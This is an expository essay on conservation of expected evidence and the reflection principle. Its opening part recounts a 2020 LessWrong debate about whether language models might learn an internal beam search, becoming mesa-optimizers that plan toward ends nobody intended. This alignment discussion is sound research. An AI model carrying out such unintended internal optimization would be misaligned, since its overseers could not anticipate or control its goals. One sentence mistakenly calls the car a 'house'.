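# Conservation of Expected Evidence and Lookahead in Next-Step Prediction

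## Can a text predictor gain by looking ahead?

Conservation of expected evidence is the theorem in probability theory that a reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. In 2020, participants in a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, applied the theorem to language models, which predict text word by word. Some argued from it that a good enough predictor of the next word gains nothing by working out how the rest of the sentence might go.

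The choice between "a" and "an" shows why looking ahead might seem to help. Suppose a story breaks off after the words "The keeper opened the gate, and out walked". An indefinite article may well come next, but which one depends on the word after it. It would be "an" before "elephant" or "orangutan" and "a" before "tiger" or "lion". A person filling the gap would probably think of the animal first. If she gives the elephant 30%, the orangutan 10%, the tiger 35% and the lion 25%, and ignores complications such as "an old tiger", she arrives at 40% for "an". Should a machine that forecasts the article also go through the animals first, or does a good forecast of the article already reflect them?

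### Next-step prediction and log loss

A next-step predictor takes a history h, the sequence so far, and returns a probability for each item x that could come next. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list for GPT-3, the model at issue in 2020, has about 50,000 entries. Generating text requires a separate rule for picking one token using these probabilities. That token is added to the history, and the predictor runs again.

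Training needs no such rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model, on a large, fixed body of text. At each position in a document, the model receives the tokens up to that point and assigns probabilities to the next one. The training program looks up the token that follows, computes a penalty, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that this token would have received somewhat more probability. At the next position, the history contains the document's own token, whatever the model predicted. The model's predictions therefore have no effect on the text it has to predict. Current chat systems are trained further after this stage, often on text they have generated themselves, but the argument of 2020 was about this stage.

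The penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. A single token is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, but the average loss over many tokens is much stronger evidence. Suppose that after a certain opening the next token is "an" one time in four and "a" the other three times. A model that gives "an" a probability of 25% has an average loss of 0.56. An even split between the two raises the average to 0.69. Giving "an" only 5% is overconfident and raises it further, to 0.79, because the loss is large each time "an" comes.

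The forecast with the lowest expected log loss is always the true conditional distribution, P(x | h), which gives the probability of each next item given the history. A predictor that returns this distribution for every history is an optimal predictor. Its expected loss in the example is still 0.56, because the history leaves the next token uncertain. Other histories leave almost no uncertainty. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of the text "5 + 4 =", after which the next token should be "9", so a model under pressure to predict well has to learn some arithmetic. Log loss depends only on the probabilities a predictor returns. If those are the same, a memorized table of sums scores the same as a working procedure for addition, and a predictor that reaches "an" by anticipating "elephant" scores the same as one that uses a shortcut.

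### Rollouts and beam search

Lookahead means considering possible continuations of the sequence before settling the forecast of the next item. The simplest method is to run the predictor on its own output, sampling a token from its forecast, adding it to the history, and repeating until the sentence ends. The result is a rollout, one way the text might continue according to the predictor's forecasts. In the story of the gate, one rollout might produce a tiger with a torn ear and another an elephant. A hundred rollouts give a rough picture of where the story could be heading.

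Beam search is more selective. It extends several candidate continuations side by side, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens along each, and after every step keeps only the few with the highest product. The number it keeps is the beam width. It keeps more than one because the most likely first word may not begin the most likely phrase. Suppose that after "The", the word "old" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" has 0.4. Many nouns can follow "old", and the most likely has a probability of only 0.4, while "barked" follows "dog" with a probability of 0.9. Greedy selection, which takes the most likely word at each step, chooses "old" and ends up with a phrase of probability 0.20. A beam of width two keeps both "old" and "dog" for another step and finds "dog barked", which has a probability of 0.36.

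A large set of rollouts contains unlikely continuations in proportion to their probability, whereas beam search keeps only the most probable continuations it finds.

Engineers have mostly used beam search to generate text. It has worked well in machine translation, where a sentence has something close to a right answer, but badly in open-ended writing, where it tends to produce repetition. These results don't settle whether looking ahead improves prediction, because a procedure that generates poor text can still improve the forecast of the next token in text someone else wrote.

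### The exchange of 2020

In the LessWrong post *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*, John Maxwell argued that a text predictor could gain by looking ahead. He defended the argument in replies collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the concept of mesa-optimization. Training is an optimization, a search for weights that give a low loss. A mesa-optimizer is a model that is produced by such a search and performs its own optimization when it runs. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above. A language model with a beam search in its weights would be a mesa-optimizer, because it would be searching for the most probable continuation.

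Maxwell's example was a poem about cheeses in rhyming couplets. The first couplet rhymes "white" with "night", and the third line begins "Cheddar is". A decent language model will give its highest probability to "orange", which describes cheddar correctly but is nearly impossible to rhyme. Maxwell supposed that the poem in the training data instead continues with "marigold" and rhymes it with "old". He compared how two predictors would handle this token: ordinary GPT, which he called naive, and "beam search amplified" GPT. The amplified version runs a beam search with the naive model, then returns a weighted average of the first words of the surviving completions and the naive forecast. Since the search finds many good ways to finish the couplet after "marigold" and few after "orange", the amplified forecast gives "marigold" more probability and has a lower log loss on the poem.

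Maxwell then argued that when the training program adjusts the weights after this token, it moves the naive model towards the forecast that the amplified model would have made. If enough tokens in the training data are like this one, the adjustments favour weights that carry out the search inside the network. He thought a transformer could learn beam search unusually easily, because the search needs few sequential steps and a transformer can perform only a limited number of them for each token. The model might then use the search for other tasks. If it can search continuations for a rhyme, it can perhaps search chess games for one that Black wins. Maxwell worried that a model that learned to plan because planning helps to predict text would end up planning for purposes that nobody had intended.

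He did not know how often text contains situations like the cheese poem, and he allowed that a model might learn which words rhyme well more easily than it learns to search. Human text is also full of small surprises, so a procedure that searches for the most predictable continuation may look for something the author was never going to write. He proposed testing the idea by building the amplified predictor and checking whether it gives real text a higher probability, preferably with the older GPT-2, in case GPT-3 was already doing the search internally.

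David Scott Krueger, a machine learning researcher then commenting as capybaralet, raised the objection from conservation of expected evidence, though he said he had not yet read the post. He pointed out that GPT-3 does next-step prediction and never trains on its own outputs, so it should match the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. One can regard that probability as already taking into account all the ways the text might continue. For someone who knows that probability, conservation of expected evidence rules out any gain from a beam search, because searching through possible futures adds no new fact about the text and only spells out what the present forecast implies.

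In the next sentence, Krueger conceded that estimating the probability efficiently, as a transformer must in a single pass through the network, might sometimes involve approximations to beam search. Maxwell replied that his post explored exactly this possibility. After that, they talked mostly about safety. They discussed whether one can prevent mesa-optimization altogether, which Krueger doubted, or should instead manage the incentives that training creates.

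A second critic, who wrote under the pseudonym nostalgebraist, began instead by comparing language modelling to weather forecasting, where even the best possible forecast quickly loses accuracy as it extends further ahead. He argued that people write to tell readers something they could not have worked out from the earlier text, and that a model has only uncertain information about who the writer is. A predicted continuation will therefore diverge from the real one after a few steps, so searching through predicted continuations will be of little use. On this view, "orange" was not even a bad guess for the cheese poem, since an author might have put it there precisely to illustrate how hard it is to rhyme.

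This objection is weaker than Krueger's, and Maxwell had a fair reply to it. He wrote that lookahead doesn't have to be accurate as long as it improves the forecast of the next word, and that even a vague idea of where a text is heading is better than none. In the gate story, a sound estimate of how often the animals' names in such stories begin with a vowel would be enough, even if the predictor couldn't guess the right animal.

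nostalgebraist replied by restating Krueger's point in a phrase that caught on. If lookahead could reveal facts to an optimal next-step predictor, he argued, "it should already have those facts priced in to its next-step prediction." The phrase comes from financial markets, where expected news is "priced in" if the share price already reflects it. He anticipated the objection that internal lookahead might be how the facts get into the prediction. On that view, the network consists of an otherwise good predictor that ignores the future and a search that runs on top of it. He saw no reason why a trained network would divide its work this way, since a beam search would take up many parameters and bring only small benefits.

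Maxwell agreed that lookahead cannot improve a perfectly optimal predictor, since nothing can, but he replied that this did not apply to his case. His post was about the structures that training might favour while the predictor is still suboptimal, and he expected the predictor to remain suboptimal when training ended.

Steve Byrnes, another participant, raised the example of "a" and "an". Maxwell had been unsure how often a model has reason to look ahead. Byrnes thought it was very often and perhaps always, since most sentences require some idea of their structure to get the next word right. But he did not think that GPT did this with anything like a beam search. He pictured concepts that extend over many tokens, such as the idea that a familiar idiom has begun or that the sentence is about to become a question. Maxwell classed these as learned heuristics, which worried him far less than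 a general search that a model could use for other purposes. By this point "lookahead" had two meanings in the discussion. Maxwell meant a procedure that goes through continuations, while Byrnes thought a forecast could take account of what was coming without any such procedure.

So the dispute was narrower than it first appears. Krueger and nostalgebraist had made a claim about a predictor that knows P(x | h), while Maxwell had made one about a network still learning it. He conceded their claim in a sentence, as if it were obvious, but nobody in the exchange wrote out a proof or said exactly what kinds of lookahead the claim covers. Is the argument valid for an optimal predictor, and on what assumptions? If it is, does it tell us anything about a trained one?

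## Why the expected posterior equals the prior

Krueger's objection to Maxwell rests on the theorem that a reasoner's expected posterior equals her prior. Her prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis H before seeing a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Her expected posterior is the weighted average of her posteriors over the possible outcomes. Proving the theorem takes little more than the definition of conditional probability.

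Suppose a woman wants to buy a second-hand car and is 90% sure that it is sound. She can have a mechanic inspect it. His inspection passes 95% of sound cars, but also 15% of faulty ones, because some faults are hard to find. Let H be the hypothesis that the car is sound and E the outcome that it passes. How confident should she expect to be that the car is sound once she has the report?

### The proof

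A sound car either passes or doesn't, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The conditional probability P(H | E) is by definition P(H and E) divided by P(E), which means that P(H and E) equals P(E) × P(H | E). The same holds for not-E. Substituting both gives

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E).

The right-hand side is the expected posterior, so the proof is complete.

The probability that the car is sound and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the probability that it is faulty and passes is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. The car therefore passes with probability 0.87, and a pass raises the buyer's confidence that it is sound to 0.855 / 0.87 = 0.983. It fails with probability 0.13. Sound cars account for 0.045 of that, so a failure lowers her confidence to 0.045 / 0.13 = 0.346.

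| Inspection | Probability | Posterior for "sound" | Change from 0.9 | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.87 | 0.983 | +0.083 | +0.072 |
| Fail | 0.13 | 0.346 | −0.554 | −0.072 |

A small rise is likely and a large fall is unlikely, and the two cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities. Because the fall is rare, it has to be large to offset the rise. Someone already at 0.9 has little room to rise, and if she is nearly sure of a pass, she learns little from seeing one.

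The proof works for any number of outcomes. If the mechanic awards one of several grades, let e1, e2, ..., en be outcomes of which exactly one will occur. The cases "H and e1", "H and e2" and so on then divide H up without overlap, and

P(H) = P(e1) × P(H | e1) + ... + P(en) × P(H | en).

This is an instance of the law of total expectation, also called the law of iterated expectations. LessWrong's wiki entry on conservation of expected evidence lists both as alternative names. The law covers any quantity that has an average, so it also applies to the buyer's estimate of next year's repair bill.

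The equality also holds after each new piece of evidence. If the buyer orders a second inspection, her expected posterior is her current belief, which is 0.983 if the house passed the first inspection and 0.346 if it failed. A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. The economics paper *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) describes the fact that beliefs form a martingale as a fundamental property of Bayesian updating.

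### Evidence that counts as proof either way

The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. His essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the theorem as a rule that every expectation of evidence comes with "an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence". The two expectations are equal when each is measured as the probability of an outcome times the size of the change it would cause in the probability of H, as in the last column of the table. One special case is that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If finding something would raise the probability of H, failing to find it after looking must lower that probability, though perhaps only slightly.

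Yudkowsky's main example was the German witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit, attacked them in *Cautio Criminalis*, which appeared anonymously in 1631. In the part translated as *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, he follows an accused woman, whom he calls Gaia, through the procedure. An immoral life counts as strong evidence against her, but a good life counts equally, since witches try to appear virtuous. Fear in prison is taken as a sign of a guilty conscience, and so is evidence against her, but so is a lack of fear, since witches hold their heads high. If a woman runs away after hearing that someone has denounced her, this proves a bad conscience, and if she stays, the devil is holding her there.

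The two halves of such a dilemma cannot both be evidence of guilt. The prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors, so it cannot be lower than both of them. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that Gaia is guilty before he learns how she has lived. He thinks he is equally likely to hear of a good life or a bad one, and hearing of a bad one would raise his probability to 50%. Then hearing of a good one must lower it to 10%. If either report would raise it, his 30% was too low by his own standards.

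The judges' mistake was to ask only whether a witch would behave in a certain way. Behaviour is evidence of guilt only if it is more probable for a witch than for an innocent woman, so fear and the lack of fear cannot both be evidence of guilt. Spee pointed out that an innocent woman might well be afraid, because she has heard about the tortures, or calm, because she knows that she is innocent. The theorem doesn't determine which reaction, if either, is evidence of guilt.

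Conservation of expected evidence allows two different reactions to both count against the accused if a third counts in her favour. Spee reports that if Gaia rolled her eyes under torture, the judges concluded that she was searching for her demon lover, and if she stared, that she had found him. These two reactions don't cover every case, so a coherent judge could have held both against her if he had counted an ordinary gaze as evidence of her innocence. But in the trials nothing counted in her favour. If her face twisted in pain, the judges said she was laughing, and if she fainted, they said she was sleeping.

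### What the proof assumes

The outcomes must cover every case, and it is easy to miss one when someone else controls the evidence. Suppose the seller commissions the inspection and shows the buyer the report only if the car passes. If the buyer knows this, she should treat silence as a failed inspection and lower her confidence to 0.346. If she ignores the silence and stays at 0.9, her posteriors average 0.972, and the seller can expect to raise her confidence whatever state the car is in.

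She must also update by conditional probability, moving to P(H | E) when she learns E and to P(H | not-E) when she learns not-E. A buyer who loves the car might explain away a bad report and lower her probability only to 0.7. Her expected posterior would then be 0.946, so she could foresee that the inspection would, on average, raise her confidence. The theorem does not settle how she should regard opinions she expects to reach in other ways, such as by drinking. The reflection principle, a more contested thesis, addresses that question.

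The hypothesis has to stay the same throughout, which is why Yudkowsky wrote of confidence in "a fixed proposition". The equality fails for the buyer's confidence in whichever verdict she favours at the time. Today she is 90% confident in "sound". Tomorrow she will be 98.3% confident in "sound" after a pass or 65.4% confident in "faulty" after a failure, so her expected confidence in her verdict is 94%. The expected value is higher than today's because "my verdict" means "sound" after a pass and "faulty" after a failure.

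The weights in the average are the reasoner's own probabilities, so the theorem holds even if her prior is foolish. A buyer who gives every wreck she looks at a 90% chance of being sound satisfies it as well as an expert does. The theorem doesn't guarantee calibration, which is whether her forecasts match the actual frequencies.

### Updates whose direction is foreseeable

Forecasts often drift in one direction for weeks, which can look like a violation of the theorem. If a forecaster can tell that her estimate will probably be lower next week, it seems she should lower it today. LessWrong's wiki entry advises anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now.

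Taken literally, the advice is wrong. The car buyer is 87% confident that her probability will rise, yet 0.9 is the correct probability for her to hold today. If she moved to 0.983 in advance, she would be ignoring the 13% chance of a failure. The theorem fixes only the average of the possible updates. It doesn't require rises and falls to be equally likely or updates to be small. In the example, her probability moves by an average of 0.144, counting rises and falls alike.

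Forecasts for questions with a deadline can drift in one direction for a long time. Suppose a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting in any week in which it has not erupted yet, and a forecaster has to estimate the probability that it will erupt within ten weeks. Her forecast should start at 65.1%. After a quiet week it should be 61.3%, because only nine weeks are left. The forecast therefore has a 90% chance of falling by about four points and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, which average to 65.1%. If the volcano stays quiet, the forecast will fall week after week even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

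A forecast above 50% will more often end at 100% than at zero, but it can still be more likely to fall than to rise at the next step. In the volcano example, the eruption is more likely than not, yet the forecast falls in most weeks.

The theorem rules out an expected profit from the drift. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the car is sound, and the buyer can trade it at whatever price matches her current probability. She buys it for $90 today, planning to sell it after the inspection. She has an 87% chance of gaining $8.28 and a 13% chance of losing $55.38, so her expected profit is zero. In this sense, her forecast already accounts for what the inspection might show. A forecast that rises 87 times in 100 is flawed only if the rises add up to more than the falls.

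### The expected update if the hypothesis is true

The buyer's expected update is zero because she does not know whether the car is sound. Someone who did know would expect her probability to change. If the car is sound, it passes with probability 0.95, rather than the 0.87 she assigns, and her expected posterior is 0.95 × 0.983 + 0.05 × 0.346 = 0.951. If it is faulty, her expected posterior is 0.442. She gives these two cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so her overall expected posterior is 0.9, the same as her prior.

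Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved a general result: under the probabilities that apply if a hypothesis is true, its expected posterior is never below its prior, and equals the prior only if the evidence carries no information about that hypothesis. When the question is just whether H is true, an outcome raises the probability of H if it is more likely under H than the reasoner, being unsure of H, supposed. If H is true, she will therefore meet such outcomes more often than she expected.

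The words "on average" in their title matter because a single observation can lower someone's probability for the truth most of the time and still raise it on average. In their example, Alice gives a 10% probability to a die being loaded so that it shows five spots with probability 1/5, and 90% to the die being fair. Suppose it is loaded and she throws it once. With probability 80% she sees another number and her probability that it is loaded falls to 9.64%. With probability 20% she sees a five and it rises to 11.8%. Her expected posterior is therefore 10.06%, slightly above her prior.

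Francetich and Kreps also bounded the chance that she will be badly misled over many observations. If a true hypothesis starts at 0.9, the chance that its probability ever falls below 0.01 is at most 2.3%, whatever the sequence of tests, provided she has the right likelihoods for the evidence. The colleagues they asked in economics and statistics departments had not known the basic result, though none was surprised by it. The more ardent Bayesians objected that the result was unnatural to state, since a reasoner can't average over outcomes using a truth she doesn't know.

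### Why learn anything?

If the buyer expects to be exactly as confident after the inspection as before, why have the car inspected? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs a related problem that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything the bettor knows. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both numbers are correct. The problem is to explain what makes the second a better guide.

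The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a reasoner who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she acts. She expects to do better if some result she thinks possible would make a different act best.

Suppose the buyer would gain $1,000 from a sound car and lose $4,000 on a faulty one. Buying without an inspection has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = $500, more than the $0 from walking away. With a free inspection, she can buy the car only if it passes. The passing cases then contribute 0.855 × 1,000 − 0.015 × 4,000 = $795 to her expected value and the failing cases contribute nothing, so the inspection is worth 795 − 500 = $295 to her. If she bought the car whatever the mechanic found, the failing cases would contribute −$295 and her expected value would still be $500.

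The general proof follows the same lines. The evidence lets her choose the best act for each outcome separately, whereas without it she must use the same act under every outcome. She can still choose the same act every time when she has the evidence, so the extra freedom cannot lower her expected utility.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses conservation of expected evidence to prove Good's theorem, though the two may seem to conflict. The expected values of buying the car and of walking away are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the car is sound. The value of the better option follows whichever line is higher, so it forms a curve that bends upwards, here at a probability of 0.8. For any such curve, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at their average. The points are the possible posteriors, and by conservation their average is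 the prior. The inspection therefore cannot have a negative value. Its value is positive here because the two posteriors lie on either side of the bend. If a faulty car would cost the buyer only $400, she would buy it even after it failed the inspection, so the inspection would be worth nothing to her.

According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that the reasoner is certain she will update by conditional probability and then choose the best act, and that the test does not change the thing it tests. He illustrates the last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. The theorem fails in some versions of decision theory that treat an act as evidence about the state of the world.

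Others had the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage included one in his 1954 textbook. Torsell adds a neglected forerunner, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, accepted Good's proof but wanted an answer that didn't refer to acts or utility. He conjectured that a reasoner should expect relevant evidence to raise the probability she gives to whichever hypothesis is true, and Mark Sellke proved it. The buyer gives "sound" a probability of 0.9 and "faulty" a probability of 0.1, so her expected probability for the true hypothesis is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She expects it to rise to 0.9 × 0.951 + 0.1 × 0.558 = 0.912 after the inspection.

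This is compatible with conservation because "whichever hypothesis is true" is not a fixed hypothesis. Several readers of Fernandez's post missed the difference at first because his formula looks almost the same as the conservation formula. The principle also follows from the result of Francetich and Kreps, because if the expected posterior of each hypothesis is at least its prior when that hypothesis is true, the same holds on average over the hypotheses.

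A parallel result concerns log loss, the penalty used to train language models. The entropy of a distribution is the average log loss of its predictions when outcomes are drawn from that same distribution. The buyer's distribution over whether the car is sound has an entropy of 0.325. A pass would reduce it to 0.087, and a failure would raise it to 0.645 because she would be much less sure about the car. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of a pass and a failure, is 0.160, so she expects the inspection to reduce her log loss by 0.165. This expected reduction is the mutual information between the evidence and the hypothesis. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

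About four fifths of the gain comes from the 10% of cases where the car is faulty, because she starts out badly wrong and the inspection usually corrects her. The gain in log loss comes entirely from learning the mechanic's result and, unlike the inspection's dollar value, doesn't depend on whether the buyer would act differently. Yudkowsky correspondingly concludes that evidence she only expects to see should not change her belief at all.

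### What one person expects of another's beliefs

Conservation applies to a reasoner's expectation of her own posterior. Suppose the buyer's brother agrees with her about how reliable the mechanic's inspection is, but gives the car only a 50% chance of being sound. He thinks it will pass with probability 0.55, while she thinks 0.87. He therefore expects her probability that the car is sound to fall from 0.9 to 0.55 × 0.983 + 0.45 × 0.346 = 0.696. She expects his to rise from 0.5 to 0.759. Each expects the evidence to move the other's probability towards their own, but expects no average change in their own probability.

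Kartik and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind and named it "information validates the prior". According to the theorem, each person expects evidence to move the other's estimate towards their own prior but not past it, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

With only two possibilities, all this follows from the figures already computed. The buyer's expected posterior is 0.951 if the car is sound and 0.442 if it is faulty. An observer who gives "sound" a probability of a therefore expects the buyer's posterior to be 0.442 + 0.509 × a. When a is 0.9, the buyer's own prior, the result is 0.9, which is conservation of expected evidence. When a is lower, the observer expects her probability to fall, but by less than the full gap between their priors, because the slope, 0.509, is below 1. A more informative inspection has a steeper slope. At a slope of 1 the inspection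 reveals the truth, so the observer expects the buyer's posterior to equal his prior on average, and she expects his to equal hers.

With more than two possibilities, the theorem needs further conditions. The possible states must have an order, higher test results must favour higher states throughout, and the ratio between the two people's probabilities must rise or fall steadily from the lowest state to the highest. Suppose the question is whether the car will last zero, one or two more years. The brother thinks it is probably either a wreck or a bargain, so his probabilities are 45%, 10% and 45%, an average of 1.0 years. The buyer's are 5%, 80% and 15%, an average of 1.1. If an inspection reveals only whether the car will last two years, the brother expects her average to rise to about 1.42, further from his own, because he thinks a two-year car is much more likely than she does, even though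 his average is lower.

When the conditions hold, Kartik and colleagues show that both people expect more informative evidence to leave their beliefs closer together on average. A particular result can still increase their disagreement. If the buyer starts at 0.9 and the seller at 0.99, they differ by 0.09. A failed inspection lowers her probability to 0.346 and his to 0.853, so they then differ by 0.507, even though both updated correctly on the same report.

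## When a person may foresee her own change of mind

The proof that the car buyer's expected posterior equals her prior assumes that tomorrow she will form her posterior by conditioning today's probabilities on what she learns. People often know beforehand that they won't do this, because they will be drunk or will have forgotten something. Should a person's belief today still equal the average of the beliefs she expects to have later?

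### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that it should. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published a more general argument the year before, which also covers estimates of other quantities. Let P0 stand for a person's probabilities today and P1 for her probabilities at some later time. Van Fraassen's reflection principle requires that

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r.

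On the supposition that she will later give A a probability of r, a person should give A a probability of r now, treating her later self as an expert. If the car buyer supposes that tomorrow she will be 98.3% sure that the car is sound, she should already be 98.3% sure under that supposition.

Reflection implies that the expected update is zero. The proof for the mechanic's grades applies again, with her possible later beliefs in place of the grades:

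P0(A) = sum over r of P0(P1(A) = r) × P0(A | P1(A) = r).

By reflection the last factor is r, so the right-hand side is her expected later belief.

A person's expected later belief can equal her present belief even when Reflection fails. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) works through, with numbers, an example by Patrick Maher in which a magician called Persi reports how a fair coin landed. His friend is 90% sure that he knows the result and thinks he is otherwise guessing, so she gives his report a 95% chance of being correct. But Persi is so eloquent that she knows she will believe him completely, so her probability for heads will go to 1 if he reports heads and to 0 if he reports tails. She thinks the two reports are equally likely, so her expected later belief is 0.5, the same as her belief today. Reflection fails because, supposing that she will become certain of heads, she should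 now be only 95% sure that the coin landed heads. She can foresee that she will overreact, but not whether toward heads or tails.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen argued for the principle with bets. He assumed that someone who gives A a probability of p will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. If she violates reflection, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets over time that together lose her money whatever happens, even though each bet is fair by her probabilities when she accepts it. Philosophers call such a series a Dutch book.

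The best-known counterexample to reflection also shows how the bets work. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she will take LSQ tonight, and that nothing else could make her so confident. Today she gives herself a 1% chance of being able to fly, whether or not she takes the drug. This figure is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

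The bookmaker makes two deals with her today. He pays her $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if she can fly, and they agree to cancel the sale unless she is 99% confident tomorrow that she can fly. They also bet $49 at even odds on whether she will take the drug, and she wins if she does. If she takes it, she will value the ticket at $99 tomorrow, and he will sell it back to her at that price. She loses $98 on the ticket and wins $49 on the drug, so she is down $49. If she doesn't take it, the ticket sale is cancelled and she loses the $49 bet.

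In general, let n be the probability she gives A today if she supposes that she will later give it r, and let d be the chance that she will later give it r. For a $1 ticket, the bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit of d times the difference between r and n. If r is below n, he takes the other side of every bet.

So the argument seems to show that she should already be 99% confident that she will be able to fly if she takes LSQ. That is absurd, since taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly. The problem isn't limited to reflection, because David Lewis had used bets of the same form to defend updating by conditional probability. Anyone who rejects the argument for reflection has to explain why Lewis's argument still works, or reject it too.

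Christensen denied that a person's beliefs must cohere over time. He held that someone who believes A today and not-A tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Skyrms (1993) replied that the coherence at issue is that of a strategy for changing one's beliefs, not just of a pair of belief states. A person who knows today how she would respond to each result already has such a strategy.

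Briggs kept Lewis's argument and rejected van Fraassen's. Nothing is wrong with the bets the woman makes today. If she took the drug, still couldn't fly, and a friend stopped her from buying back the ticket, she would finish $50 ahead. The bookmaker's sure profit depends on what the drug will do to her, which she knows about. On Briggs's account, the bets against the woman reveal self-doubt. She suspects that her later beliefs will not fit her present ones, and that suspicion can be entirely reasonable. But someone who takes the drug does fail to update by conditional probability, and Lewis's bets reveal that failure.

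Philosophers still disagree about the betting argument for reflection. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argued that someone who updates by conditional probability faces no sure loss for violating reflection, unless one also assumes that she is infallible. Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, replied by pointing out that Rescorla uses a weakened concept of sure loss and demands less self-knowledge. The counterexamples to reflection do not depend on how this dispute ends.

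### The drug and the forgotten dinner

William Talbott (1991) described a case of ordinary forgetting. A woman is eating spaghetti. She expects that she will later forget what she ate this evening and remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. She is therefore certain that her later probability for having eaten spaghetti tonight will be 10%. Under Reflection, her probability should already be 10%, even though the plate is in front of her.

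Each case breaks a condition of the theorem, though which condition LSQ breaks depends on how the drug works. If it simply makes people more confident than their evidence warrants, the woman will not move to her conditional probability. But LSQ might instead make her believe something false that would justify the confidence, for example that God has descended from the clouds and told her she can fly. She could then update correctly on this belief and still end up 99% confident, because her supposed evidence would be false.

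In the dinner case, the woman will make no mistake in her later reasoning. Someone who knows only that she eats spaghetti one evening in ten should assign a probability of 10% to having eaten it on a given evening. But she can't get from certainty to 10% by updating on new evidence, because if P(A) is 1, then P(A | E) is 1 for any evidence E she thinks possible. The theorem assumes that she keeps her old evidence as she gains more, and she will have lost some of it.

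She can foresee a change of mind even if she won't lose the memory. In a case by Frank Arntzenius (2003), monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller will go to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, the monks will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. Suppose the coin sends her through the mountains. On the path she is certain of her route, and nobody will alter her memories. But once she has arrived, she will be only 50% confident that she came through the mountains, since she would remember mountains either way.

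Some philosophers have amended the principle to deal with lost information. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) has a person defer to what her later self would believe if that self also had the evidence she has now. If told about the spaghetti, the later self would be certain of it, so the diner can stay certain. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking principle for changes such as forgetting. The diner's later belief of 10% fits this principle. She will think there is a 10% chance that she was certain of spaghetti at the table and a 90% chance that she was certain of something else, so her belief then will equal the average of the beliefs she thinks she may have had.

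### When reflection binds

Jonathan Weisberg (2007) and Briggs worked out conditions under which reflection follows from the probability axioms. Briggs requires the person to be certain that she will update by conditional probability and that what she takes as evidence will be true. The person must also know her own present probabilities, and her possible bodies of evidence must exclude one another and cover every case. Her later probability for A will then be r exactly when she learns one of the pieces of evidence E for which P0(A | E) = r. Supposing that it will be r therefore amounts to supposing that one of these is true. Her present probability for A is r given each of them, so it is also r given that one of them is true.

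Whether a person may foresee her own change of mind depends on how she expects to respond to evidence, even if she will in fact respond differently. A buyer who will handle a bad report correctly, but suspects that she will explain it away, should expect her confidence to rise on average. According to Briggs, Weisberg found that a later argument of van Fraassen's confused the opinions a person might reach with the opinions she thinks she might reach.

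Few people are certain that they will always update correctly. For everyone else, Briggs derived a corrected principle,

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. When Persi's friend becomes certain of heads, D is 0.05. Taking the average of both sides over all the values of r shows that her expected update is the average of D. For Persi's friend, D is 0.05 after a report of heads and −0.05 after a report of tails, which cancel. For the diner, D is −0.9, and nothing offsets it.

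Skyrms gives a more gruesome case in *The Value of Knowledge*. A prisoner firmly believes that her captor, Khan, is about to put a worm into her brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If the car buyer expected such a worm before the inspection, she would expect to move to 0.346 after a pass and to 0.983 after a failure. Since a pass has a probability of 0.87, her expected later belief would be 0.429, less than half of 0.9. She should still stay at 0.9, because the fall she foresees has nothing to do with the car.

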